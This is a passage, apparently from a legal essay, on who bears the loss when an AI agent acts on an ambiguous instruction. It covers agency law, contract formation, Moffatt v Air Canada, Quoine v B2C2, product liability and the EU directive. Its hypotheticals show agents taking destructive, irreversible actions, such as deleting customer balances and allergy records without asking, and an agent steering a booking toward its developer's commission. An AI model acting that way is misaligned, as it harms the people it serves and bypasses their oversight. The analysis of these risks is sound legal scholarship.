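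Desai and Riedl would rely more on engineering, starting with application programming interfaces (APIs), which determine what requests one program will accept from another. An API could let the firm's agent archive accounts but not delete them. Desai and Riedl argue that such controls can be stronger than the law's methods of disciplining a human. That seems right for disobedience, because a person can break a rule and face the consequences later, whereas the API would prevent the agent from deleting the accounts.

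An API is less useful against literal misexecution. If the firm sometimes needs its agent to delete accounts, the database has to accept deletion requests, and it can't check whether the employee meant "delete" or "archive". For such problems, Desai and Riedl suggest training and better explanations. They propose that AI agents explain their actions beforehand as well as afterwards, so that users can prevent mistakes instead of just correcting them. This is close to Goff's advice to the human agent, except that the developer has to build it into the product.

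A court could also apply the rule for human agents to the software product, asking whether a careful person would have sought clarification before doing what the software did. But the court would have to decide what kind of person to compare it to. An AI agent may know as little about the firm as a temp does, yet it can check 10,000 account balances before a temp could open the first one, and it can send a question in a second. A court could reasonably excuse the agent for not knowing the firm's habits, but not for failing to check the balances.

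### Loyalty and the company behind the agent

An agent's loyalty matters most when an instruction leaves it a choice. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to book "a good hotel near the station", and the developer earns a commission from one of the six hotels that fit. Booking that hotel would follow the instruction, but an agent that chose it for the commission would be serving the developer at the user's expense. Desai and Riedl found that computer science's current theory of agents lacks duties of loyalty and rules on conflicts of interest. They want developers to include these duties and rules in alignment, the training that shapes a model's values and behaviour.

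One could instead treat the company that runs the software as the legal agent. Barclays acts as its customer's agent when it makes a payment, even if a computer sends the money. Unlike an AI agent, a company can owe duties and pay for breaking them.

The difficulty is that the American Law Institute's definition of agency, which Kolt quotes, requires both sides to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A developer that charges a monthly fee for software has probably agreed to supply a tool, not to act for each customer.

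Even a developer that did agree would have divided loyalties. It might serve both the buyer and the seller in the same transaction, and it would have its own revenue to consider. It might also prefer an agent that rarely interrupts people, because that makes the agent look more capable in a demonstration. A bank also has its own interests, but a payment instruction normally leaves it very little room to pursue them, whereas an instruction like "clear out the inactive accounts" leaves far more.

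### Who pays for an unreasonable reading

When a human agent misreads an instruction, the principal bears the loss if the misreading was reasonable, and the agent bears it otherwise. An AI agent can't pay, so if its developer is not a legal agent, the firm, as principal, bears the loss in both cases. Whether the misreading was reasonable then matters to the firm only if it can recover the money from someone else.

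One argument for leaving the loss with the firm is that it chose the agent and benefits from its work. Having to pay for mistakes also encourages it to supervise. Desai and Riedl mention a company whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices. The chief executive honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

But a firm using an agent can test only a limited number of phrases, and it can't retrain the model. If that firm bears the blame for every unreasonable misreading, the developer has less reason to train the agent to check before acting.

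The cost of an unreasonable reading should fall on whoever could most easily have made the agent ask first. That would be the developer if it sold an agent that permanently deletes records without describing what it is about to do, or the firm if it switched off a confirmation step the developer had included. The law on ambiguous orders can't be used to choose between them, because it was designed for disputes between a principal and an agent who could both pay. To recover the $100,000 from the developer, the firm would need a different claim, such as defective design or breach of contract.

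## When the user or the business answers to outsiders

The customers who lost $100,000 in prepaid balances have a simple claim against the firm. It still owes them what they paid for, because deleting the record of a debt doesn't cancel the debt. That holds even if nobody was careless, and regardless of what the employee meant by "clear out". The customers' main difficulty may be proving how much each had, now that the agent has deleted the accounts.

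Outsiders who had no contract with the firm need another way to attribute the agent's act to a person or business. The law has fairly clear rules for this when software makes a deal, less developed rules when it makes a statement, and no settled rules when it causes an injury.

### Deals that software makes

Suppose a café owner tells an AI agent to "order a case of coffee". The owner means the usual case of 6 bags, but the agent orders the supplier's wholesale case of 60. The owner never saw the order and doesn't want to pay for it.

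In most of the United States, a court would start with the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 allows two programs to form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. In the comments, this includes acts of the person's "electronic agent", which is treated as a tool. One example given there is a computer that orders goods when stock runs low.

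So the café owner can't escape the contract just because software placed the order. But the Act leaves the effect of the order to ordinary contract law. Its drafters assumed that a program could act only within its preset programming, though they predicted that AI might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They left the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

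A court could instead borrow the doctrine of apparent authority from agency law. Apparent authority exists when a principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that an agent has the power to act. The coffee supplier would probably succeed here too, because the order came from the café's account and asked for something the supplier sells. The Swiss businessman who made a deal with the Davos agent would have a harder time, because he would need to show that Heyneman had done something to suggest that the agent could make a 24,000-franc commitment on Heyneman's behalf. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit considers the question unsettled, but expects such cases to depend on how the consumer set up the agent and what confirmations its workflow included.

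If the café owner starts selling the extra coffee after discovering the mistake, rejecting the order later will also be difficult, just as accepting some of the coconut oil counted against Weiss.

### Undoing a mistaken deal

Section 10 of the Act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's software. If a customer types 1,000 instead of 100 into a shop's automated ordering system, and the system offers no chance to prevent or correct the error, the customer can cancel the order. To do so, the customer must notify the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms and conditions, but it can avoid such cancellations by showing a confirmation screen.

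In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood interpret this provision more broadly. They suggest that when a shopping agent buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, the customer could reverse the purchase if the agent provided no way to prevent or correct the error.

That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the text. Section 10 covers an individual's own error in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". Under the official comments, other rules, chiefly the law of mistake, govern errors made by the software itself. The café owner could argue that the agent belongs to its developer, so the owner's error was made in dealing with another person's agent. But the owner would then have to return the coffee to the developer, which never sold it.

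The owner would have a better argument if the supplier ran the agent and the owner had typed "a case of coffee" into it. Even then, a court would have to decide whether the owner erred by using an ambiguous phrase or the agent erred by misreading it, because the Act treats human errors and system errors differently. Both kinds of error can occur when an agent takes an instruction too literally.

The general law of mistake is less generous. Stern and Greenwood set out the American test for a mistake by one party. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract, it must have a material effect that harms the mistaken party, and that party must not bear the risk of it. It must also be true either that the other side knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

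In their example, an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer attending a conference in Paris, Texas. A French hotel receiving an ordinary booking has no reason to suspect a mistake. If the agent leaves a note saying the guest is coming for the conference in Texas, the hotel arguably should notice. Many orders that follow the user's words but not their intent look ordinary to outsiders, so the user will often have to honour the deal and try to recover the cost from someone else.

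### What the business knew

Companies were blaming computers for unwanted contracts long before AI agents existed. One example is *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit decided in 1972. Bockhorst's car insurance had lapsed when he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian at 12:45 a.m. on October 4, 1969. Later that morning, he mailed a premium payment and told State Farm's local agent about the accident. The agent forwarded the payment without mentioning the accident or when the money had arrived. The company's computer then reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m., 44 minutes before the accident.

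State Farm argued that the computer had issued the reinstatement automatically and that the company had never intended to give up its right to refuse cover. The court enforced the policy, writing, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." Several employees had known about the accident before the notice went out, and the court held that the company could not rely on one department's ignorance of what another knew.

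The computer had processed the payment normally but lacked a fact that would have changed the result, much as the firm's AI agent hadn't been told that "clearing out" accounts meant archiving them. State Farm and the firm could each have supplied the missing fact. But the court relied heavily on what State Farm's employees knew, so the case doesn't establish that a business must honour everything its software produces when nobody knew anything was wrong.

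In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), neither side knew about the disputed deals until their programs had made them. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and supplied most of its market-making orders. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its pricing program, so the program lost access to outside market data. As the number of orders on the exchange fell, Quoine's system calculated that two customers trading with borrowed money might not be able to repay their loans. It then automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

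The exchange matched those purchases with orders from B2C2, a trading firm whose program was offering to sell ether for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had included this price partly so that the program would always have a price to use, even if the market had no orders. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

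Quoine argued that the two customers had made a mistake that B2C2 should not be allowed to exploit. The court had to decide whose knowledge of the mistake counted. Because the programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), the majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew between writing the program and the trade. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he had set out to take advantage of such a mistake. The answer to both questions was no, so the trades stood. The majority also thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contracts.

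Lord Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The morning after the trades, Boonen had sent Quoine an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown", and Mance thought any reasonable trader would also have realised at once that there had been a major breakdown. He would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades because nobody had yet relied on them to their detriment.

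The majority's approach is hard to apply to AI agents. The developer of a general-purpose model has probably never thought about coffee orders, and the user may have typed only one sentence. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the question of whose state of mind matters when a party contracts through AI whose output is not fixed. Astris Law's *When Your AI Agent Gets It Wrong, Who Carries the Can?* (2026) also describes the programmer test as hard to use when no human set the parameters that produced the result.

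Mance's test avoids this difficulty because a judge doesn't have to find anyone who foresaw the particular deal. An order for 60 bags of coffee might not be strange enough to satisfy the test, since cafés sometimes stock up, but an order for 60,000 would be. But the test could make businesses less confident that an automated deal was final. The majority objected to giving the parties a last look at terms after they had chosen to trade without one.

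### Statements that outsiders rely on

An agent can also cost someone money by giving them wrong information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death in November 2022. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which excluded requests made after travel.

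Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information the chatbot provided. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the claim "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

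The same reasoning could apply when an agent follows an instruction literally but not as it was meant. Suppose an employee at an internet provider tells its AI customer service agent to "offer refunds to anyone affected by the outage", meaning only customers who lost service for a whole day. The agent promises a refund to someone who was offline for five minutes, and that customer pays for a hotel room with internet access because of the promise. The customer can't know that the employee meant something narrower, so the company will struggle to use that as a defence.

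But *Moffatt* did not make businesses strictly liable for everything their chatbots tell people. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless statement, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but it had no information about how the airline had built or tested the chatbot. A company with good evidence of testing might defend itself more successfully. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether those terms protected the airline. Other courts don't have to follow the decision.

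A company can owe much more when a regulator brings the case. Astris Law describes an Australian case in which the hotel comparison site Trivago had to pay A$44.7 million in penalties for misleading customers, partly through a ranking algorithm that favoured booking sites paying higher fees over cheaper rooms. The case is good evidence that a company answers for its software's output, but weaker evidence about software that follows an instruction literally and not as intended, because nothing in Astris Law's account suggests that the algorithm departed from what Trivago wanted.

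### Carelessness by the user or the business

Suppose a hospital administrator tells an agent to "clear out inactive patient records". The agent deletes the allergy records of patients who haven't visited for a year, and one of those patients has a severe reaction to a drug. The patient hasn't made a deal with the agent or relied on anything it wrote, so the claim will probably be for negligence.

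The patient could argue that the administrator should have worded the instruction more carefully. That argument might succeed if the hospital had warned its staff that the agent could permanently delete records. Otherwise, the administrator could reply that people use phrases like "clear out" all the time and that colleagues rarely destroy anything as a result.

The patient would usually have a stronger claim against the hospital for its own carelessness. The hospital decided to let the agent delete medical records, and could have required a confirmation step or kept a backup. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to consider how carefully a business chose its supplier, tested the agent, monitored its output and responded to problems. The firm also expects the standard to rise as industry practices mature, so a precaution that seems optional today may be expected of a careful hospital in a few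 years.

If the administrator and the hospital both took reasonable care, the patient needs a legal theory that makes one of them liable for the agent's conduct.

### Treating an AI agent like an employee

The law could extend *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, to AI agents. Raji and Bashir's (2026) research review in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* includes a 2020 law review article by Lior whose title refers to "the AI Respondeat Superior Analogy".

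The analogy is attractive from the patient's point of view. If a clerk had carelessly deleted the allergy records, the hospital would be liable even if it had trained and supervised the clerk well. It seems unfair for the patient to lose that protection because the hospital replaced the clerk with software. The hospital can also insure against the agent's mistakes more easily than the patient can.

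One objection is that employers can tell employees how to do their work, whereas the user of an AI agent often can't. Independent contractors choose their own methods, and the people who hire them are usually not liable for their carelessness. Yao compares agents that carry out a user's goal to contractors because the user sets the goal and the agent works out how to achieve it. Someone who asks an agent to book a holiday has little control over how it searches, negotiates or pays, and it would be odd to hold that person more liable than someone who hires a travel agent.

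This objection is much weaker for the hospital, which can restrict the agent's permissions, write its standing instructions and require approval before it deletes anything. An employer also doesn't have to understand every detail of an employee's work to be responsible for it. Hospitals answer for the surgeons they employ, although few managers could tell a surgeon how to operate. The contractor comparison is also incomplete. An injured outsider can normally sue the contractor, but if the user of an AI agent isn't liable, the outsider needs a claim against the developer.

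Another objection is that an AI agent has no legal duties to break. The patient could sue a careless clerk as well as the hospital, but on a strict view the agent has committed no wrong that the hospital could be vicariously liable for.

Courts could solve this problem by comparing the agent with a careful clerk, who would have noticed the allergy warnings and asked before deleting the records. But the comparison doesn't help everyone harmed when an agent takes an instruction too literally. If a careful clerk would have read the instruction the same way and had no reason to ask, the agent wasn't careless either. The patient would then have to show that the administrator's wording or the hospital's precautions were careless, and would bear the loss if neither was.

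Strict liability for the user would close that gap. The comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act describe whoever uses a tool as generally responsible for its results, but they are explaining who is party to an electronic transaction, not who is liable in tort. In tort, a driver whose brakes fail without warning isn't normally liable just for using the car, and a court would need a reason to treat the user of an AI agent differently.

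### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has barred one defence but has not chosen among these theories. AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm. It passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025).

The statute doesn't make anyone liable by itself, so the patient still has to prove a claim such as negligence. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* also preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. Defendants can present evidence that someone else was at fault, but the statute doesn't set each party's share of the fault.

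The foreseeability defence makes it hard to tell which arguments the ban rules out. The hospital cannot argue, "The agent decided to delete the records by itself, so we aren't responsible." It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen that an agent would read "clear out" as "permanently delete", which relies on much the same facts. That argument would be weak for a misreading as familiar as the one in OpenAI's desktop example, but stronger if the agent had interpreted the phrase in a way nobody had seen before.

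### When the supplier is the legal agent

An outsider may be able to sue the company that supplied the AI by arguing that the company, rather than its software, acted as the deployer's legal agent. *Mobley v. Workday* involves discrimination claims against Workday, which provides employers with AI tools for screening job applicants. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that a federal court in California allowed the claims to proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers using its platform. In that ruling, the court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

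Because Workday is a company, the theory avoids a major problem with the employee analogy. It also matters to people who have no contract with the supplier. A company that screens applicants carries out part of an employer's hiring process, so it can plausibly be described as acting for the employer, but that description fits the developer of a general-purpose agent less well. The theory may also be harder to use outside discrimination law.

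Suppliers can face claims from outsiders even when an agent does exactly what its user wanted. Perplexity's Comet agent logged into users' Amazon accounts at their request to browse and buy products. In March 2026, a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding that Amazon was likely to succeed under federal and state computer misuse laws. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access, even though the users had. The case went to the Ninth Circuit. If the reasoning is upheld, a clear instruction from the user won't protect a supplier whose agent enters another party's system without that party's authorisation.

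## When the developer answers for the agent's design

A developer may be liable for harm its agent causes by acting on an ambiguous instruction if a well-designed agent would have asked first. If an agent told to "clear them out" deletes accounts, the developer can argue that the product worked, because the words allow deletion. The harm alone doesn't prove that the agent was badly designed. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) points out that all AI agents make occasional errors, and that a claimant in American product liability must trace the damage to a defect in the agent.

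### What the claimant has to prove

American courts have two main tests for a design defect, and some courts use both. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary, reasonable consumer would expect. The claimant would have to show that such a consumer expects an agent to ask before permanently deleting customer records. Good evidence might include the developer's advertising, its published guidelines and the behaviour of competing agents. But as Herbosch notes, developers can lower expectations by telling consumers about a product's limits. If a company advertises that its agent never interrupts the user, consumers have less reason to expect questions, although they may also expect the agent to understand the job.

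Under the risk-utility test, a court compares the product with a safer design that the developer could have used. The American Law Institute's Third Restatement, an influential summary of the law, requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that the product was "not reasonably safe" without it. Showing that a somewhat better design existed is therefore not enough. Herbosch counts interfaces that help people oversee an agent as possible alternatives, and these would include a confirmation step.

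A developer would struggle to argue that having an agent ask for approval is impractical. Yao notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can require approval before it edits files, runs commands or makes network requests, and that OpenAI's Codex also has approval policies. But these checks respond to technical risks, and Yao doubts that they also cover legally important ones, such as large payments or harm to third parties. An agent might ask permission to run a harmless command, then delete $100,000 in balances without asking because it was already allowed to use the tool that deletes them.

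The claimant should therefore describe the missing feature precisely. For example, the claimant could say that the agent should have stated how many customer records it was about to delete permanently and what they contained, then waited for an answer. Yao similarly suggests that the developer, the tool provider or the deployer may be liable if the Davos agent could agree to payments without a spending cap or confirmation.

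### What a question is worth

Courts can use the Hand formula to judge whether a precaution was worth taking. Judge Learned Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

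The formula comes from negligence law, but Herbosch observes that the risk-utility test relies on similar principles. Suppose an agent misreads the instruction in one of every 200 bulk deletions, and each mistake costs customers $100,000. The expected loss is 0.005 × $100,000, or $500 per deletion. A confirmation step costs about $1 per deletion, which covers roughly a minute of an employee's time and a small share of the cost of building the feature. Because that is far less than $500, leaving the step out is clearly careless.

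The court should compare the step's $1 cost with the loss it would prevent. If employees caught only 80% of the mistakes, the step would save $400 per deletion instead of $500. The step would cover its cost even if they caught only one mistake in 500.

The claimant doesn't need to know the exact error rate, which outsiders rarely have access to. If employees caught every mistake, the step would save more than it cost as long as more than one in 100,000 bulk deletions went wrong.

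### When the agent asks too often

The calculation changes if the agent asks about everything. Suppose it takes 5,000 actions a year for the firm. One is a bulk deletion, and the other 4,999 are trivial, such as correcting a phone number, with an expected loss of one cent each. Reading a request carefully costs $1 and catches every mistake. Clicking "approve" without reading carefully costs 10 cents and catches one mistake in 20.

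| Design and response | Yearly cost | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks only before the bulk deletion, and the employee reads the request. | $1 | $500 |
| The agent asks before every action, and the employee reads every request. | $5,000 | About $550 |
| The agent asks before every action, and the employee approves without reading. | $500 | About $28 |

The burden of having an agent ask about everything far outweighs the benefit, whether or not the employee reads the requests. A claimant who proposed that design as the safer alternative would probably lose. The better comparison is with an agent that asks only when the stakes are high.

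Herbosch calls the habit of approving requests automatically "alert fatigue", and OpenAI also warns about it. An agent's confirmation steps could therefore make it defective if it asked 5,000 questions a year and the user overlooked the one that mattered.

Fatigue also makes it harder to prove causation. The claimant has to show that the missing step would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If the firm's employees approve nearly everything unread and would catch only one mistake in 20, the step probably wouldn't have saved the accounts. The developer could then win even though leaving out the step would be careless under the Hand formula, because the step would save $25 per bulk deletion and cost at most $1.

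In some medical cases, courts have compensated patients for losing a chance of a better outcome. By that method, a 5% chance of saving $100,000 would be worth $5,000. Herbosch would extend the doctrine to AI systems in fields like medicine, but notes that courts mainly use it in malpractice cases. Other claimants would have a stronger case if they showed that an agent that asked selectively would have asked rarely enough for people to read its questions.

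### Carelessness on both sides

The employee could have typed "archive accounts closed by the customer" instead. The few extra seconds, worth perhaps 10 cents, would have avoided an expected loss of $500. The employee was therefore also careless under the Hand formula, if a reasonable person in the same position would have noticed the danger.

A clear instruction makes a confirmation step less useful, and a good confirmation step makes an unclear instruction fairly harmless, so the developer and the employee will each argue that the other should have taken precautions. But the developer sells to thousands of people and knows that some of them will write vague instructions, while the employee has no guarantee that the agent will ask for confirmation. A court could reasonably find both careless and divide the loss between them.

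*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that users have a duty to take reasonable care in writing their prompts. The argument concerns people who use language models to produce statements that could defame someone, but it also applies to someone who can delete customer records with a one-sentence instruction. Ayres and Balkin also expected that some models might eventually become reliable enough for users to depend on their output. If agents nearly always ask before deleting anything, an employee who relies on being asked will have a better excuse when an agent deletes something without asking.

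A developer might argue that it is not liable at all because the user was careless, as Tesla did after an accident involving a semi-autonomous car. Herbosch expects this defence to play little part in AI cases, because making it easier for someone else to be careless can itself be negligent. The defence would also encourage developers to design agents that highlight users' mistakes instead of preventing harm.

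### Warnings and foreseeable misuse

The claimant could also argue that the developer failed to warn users. Under the Third Restatement, the claimant must prove that reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without them. The employee would learn little from a notice that "AI can make mistakes". A useful warning would state that the agent may interpret phrases like "clear out" as instructions to delete, and that it can't restore what it deletes.

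An employee who reads even a good warning during training in January may not remember it in June, so the claimant would have trouble proving that the warning would have changed the employee's instruction. Customers may also never see the warning. Herbosch explains that a developer generally has to warn the people who use or oversee a product, not the people it harms. In medicine, for example, warning the doctor may be enough.

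Herbosch reads the Restatement as suggesting that a developer could avoid product liability for an unsafe agent by warning users adequately. Ayres and Balkin argue that a warning does not excuse careless design. Their position makes more sense for an agent that can delete records, because a confirmation step takes so little effort and gives the user specific information when it is needed. Warnings are more useful for risks that the developer can't easily remove, such as the agent misinterpreting a firm's internal terms.

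Ayres and Balkin also hold designers responsible for foreseeable misuse, such as when people deliberately use a language model to defame someone. Ambiguous wording is even easier to foresee, and it probably isn't misuse.

The developer is less to blame if the user has switched off the confirmation step. Yao would count that choice against the user if it was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. But permission to send replies autonomously wouldn't cover inventing damaging claims about someone. Similarly, a firm that let its agent delete duplicate records without asking would not have accepted the risk of losing its customers' balances.

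### Judging an agent without intentions

Ayres and Balkin argue that a developer's liability shouldn't depend on whether the agent meant to cause harm. They reason that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do, so requiring intention might let the people behind those programs escape liability. They would have courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or compare its conduct with an objective standard such as reasonable care. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the program would bear the liability.

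Ayres and Balkin mainly argue that the reasons for considering a person's actual state of mind don't apply to a program. In free speech cases, for example, a court may require proof that a speaker knew a statement was false, because people who feared being sued over honest mistakes might keep quiet. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. Ayres and Balkin acknowledge that people have an interest in hearing what a program produces, but do not think this justifies a weaker standard.

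They add that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an AI agent, which supports comparing the software with a careful clerk.

Even so, an objective standard doesn't make the developer liable for every mistake. Ayres and Balkin compare AI programs to defectively designed products, and note that several companies may contribute to one product by building the underlying model, adapting it or offering it to users. Each company's duty depends on its role. If the company that built the model had no control over the deletion tool, the claim about the missing confirmation step would be stronger against the company that connected the model to the tool.

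*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, citing experiments in which autonomous agents persisted with goals and formed strategies. The factors could matter for a claim that requires intent, but they would change little about the deleted accounts, because the claimant can prove a design defect without showing that the agent, or anyone else, intended the loss.

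### Obstacles in American courts

The claimant must first show that the agent is a product. Courts traditionally applied product liability to tangible goods, and sometimes held that software that provides information is a service. An agent that runs on the developer's servers for a monthly fee looks even more like a service, and the developer may never have sold it in the ordinary sense. Even so, Herbosch expects courts to treat AI agents as products.

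In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed. According to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. That distinction should help someone suing over a missing confirmation step, because such a step is part of the software itself. A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would settle the matter by classifying AI systems as products.

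The rule on purely economic loss is a more serious obstacle. Herbosch notes that it sometimes limits negligence claims and consistently limits product liability claims. The customers lost only money, which product liability doesn't cover, so they would probably fail against the developer even if the Hand formula showed that it had designed the agent carelessly.

Foreseeability is less of a problem. Herbosch sides with the scholars who hold that only the category of harm has to be foreseeable. Losing records because an agent misunderstood an instruction is a familiar category.

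Herbosch bases this argument partly on current systems being limited to specific tasks, which makes their likely harms easy to identify. The argument is less convincing for an agent that can use email, payment systems and databases. Herbosch accepts that more autonomous systems might eventually cause kinds of harm that nobody could foresee, but accidental deletion is foreseeable.

Herbosch notes that the victim of a self-driving car crash might have to show that the developer should have tested for that particular scenario, although there may be too many scenarios to test. Requiring confirmation before permanent deletion avoids much of this difficulty, because the developer only has to know that such deletion is dangerous and doesn't have to predict which phrase will cause trouble.

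### Herbosch's case for stricter liability

Herbosch thinks existing law can handle AI agents without a complete overhaul but gives developers too little incentive to improve them. Most cases about an agent's design depend on whether the developer acted reasonably. If it did, the victim or the deployer bears the loss, even though the developer knew more about the agent and could do more to improve it.

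Herbosch argues on economic grounds that developers should generally be strictly liable for the harm their agents cause. The exceptions would be harm that results from a deployer's informed and voluntary decision, and agents with large benefits to society that their developers can't charge for. For those agents, insurance schemes or public subsidies could spread some of the cost. A deployer's duty of care would increase with its knowledge of the agent's limits, which would give developers a reason to explain those limits clearly.

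Treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect would be one way to move towards strict liability. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and its maker is liable even if the maker took every possible care. Suppose a developer publishes guidelines that tell its model to ask before irreversible actions, but poor training data produces a model that misreads an instruction and acts without asking. The claimant could argue that the model departs from its intended design.

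The developer would reply that every copy of the model behaves the same way, so the problem lies in the design. Herbosch acknowledges that no established case law treats training data as a manufacturing defect. Developers might also respond by publishing vaguer guidelines, because a precise promise that the agent will ask about ambiguous instructions would be easier to use against them.

### The European directive

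The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), removes some of these obstacles. It applies to products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products, but a software update that substantially changes an older agent can bring that agent under the new rules. An update that gave a writing assistant the ability to delete files might do this if it created a new hazard and the developer's original risk assessment had not foreseen the change.

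The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems used through the cloud. Information isn't a product, and neither is source code by itself. The rules exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial agent can be liable for its defects. A company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer.

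EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and some may be late. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

### Defect and proof in Europe

A product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts consider what safety the public at large may expect, including during reasonably foreseeable use. A better product on the market doesn't by itself prove a defect. Someone suing over an agent that acted without asking would argue that the public is entitled to expect an agent to ask before doing something irreversible and dangerous.

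Several points in the directive's recitals, which explain its rules, would help this claimant. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes by a machine operator who loses concentration. A court could apply the same reasoning to a user who approves the 200th request without reading it. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

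The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but courts can order a developer to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. If the developer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant proves the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the harm. The malfunction rule probably won't help claimants in cases of literal misexecution, because an agent that followed one possible meaning of its instructions hasn't obviously malfunctioned.

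Another presumption should help the patient more. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite the disclosed evidence, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The patient would not have to explain why the model interpreted "clear out" as "delete". The developer can still rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the agent asked a clear question and the administrator approved the deletion.

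Developers can also escape liability if no one could have found the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available, although countries may restrict this defence. The defence would be weak here because this misreading is well known.

These rules apply only to product liability. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have shifted the burden of proof in other claims. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided over reviving such rules.

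### Whose losses count, and whose fault

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the European directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work. It also covers the destruction of data, unless the data is used for professional purposes.

According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell agents under their own brand are liable without fault for harm to people, but not for purely economic loss.

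The customers with prepaid balances therefore couldn't use the directive to recover their $100,000 from the developer. The firm couldn't either, because it is a company and used the deleted records for business. Both might have claims under contract or other national laws. A person whose agent deleted the family photos while tidying a desktop could claim the cost of restoring them, but would probably have no financial loss if a free backup existed.

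How much the developer owes depends partly on whether the person who wrote the ambiguous instruction is also the person it harmed. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault, so the owner of the photos might recover less because they wrote "get rid of the old stuff". But a third party's conduct does not reduce what the developer owes the victim. If a hospital administrator's vague instruction led a defective agent to delete a patient's allergy records, and the patient was injured as a result, the agent's developer would owe the patient full compensation. National law would determine whether the developer could recover part of it from the hospital.

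## How comparative fault divides a loss into shares

If the employee who typed "clear out" and the developer that left out a confirmation step were both careless, a court has to decide how much of the loss each should bear. Most American courts use comparative fault, which assigns each party at fault a percentage of the loss. A claimant's own percentage reduces what they can recover, and the other percentages determine how the defendants divide the rest.

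### From all or nothing to percentages

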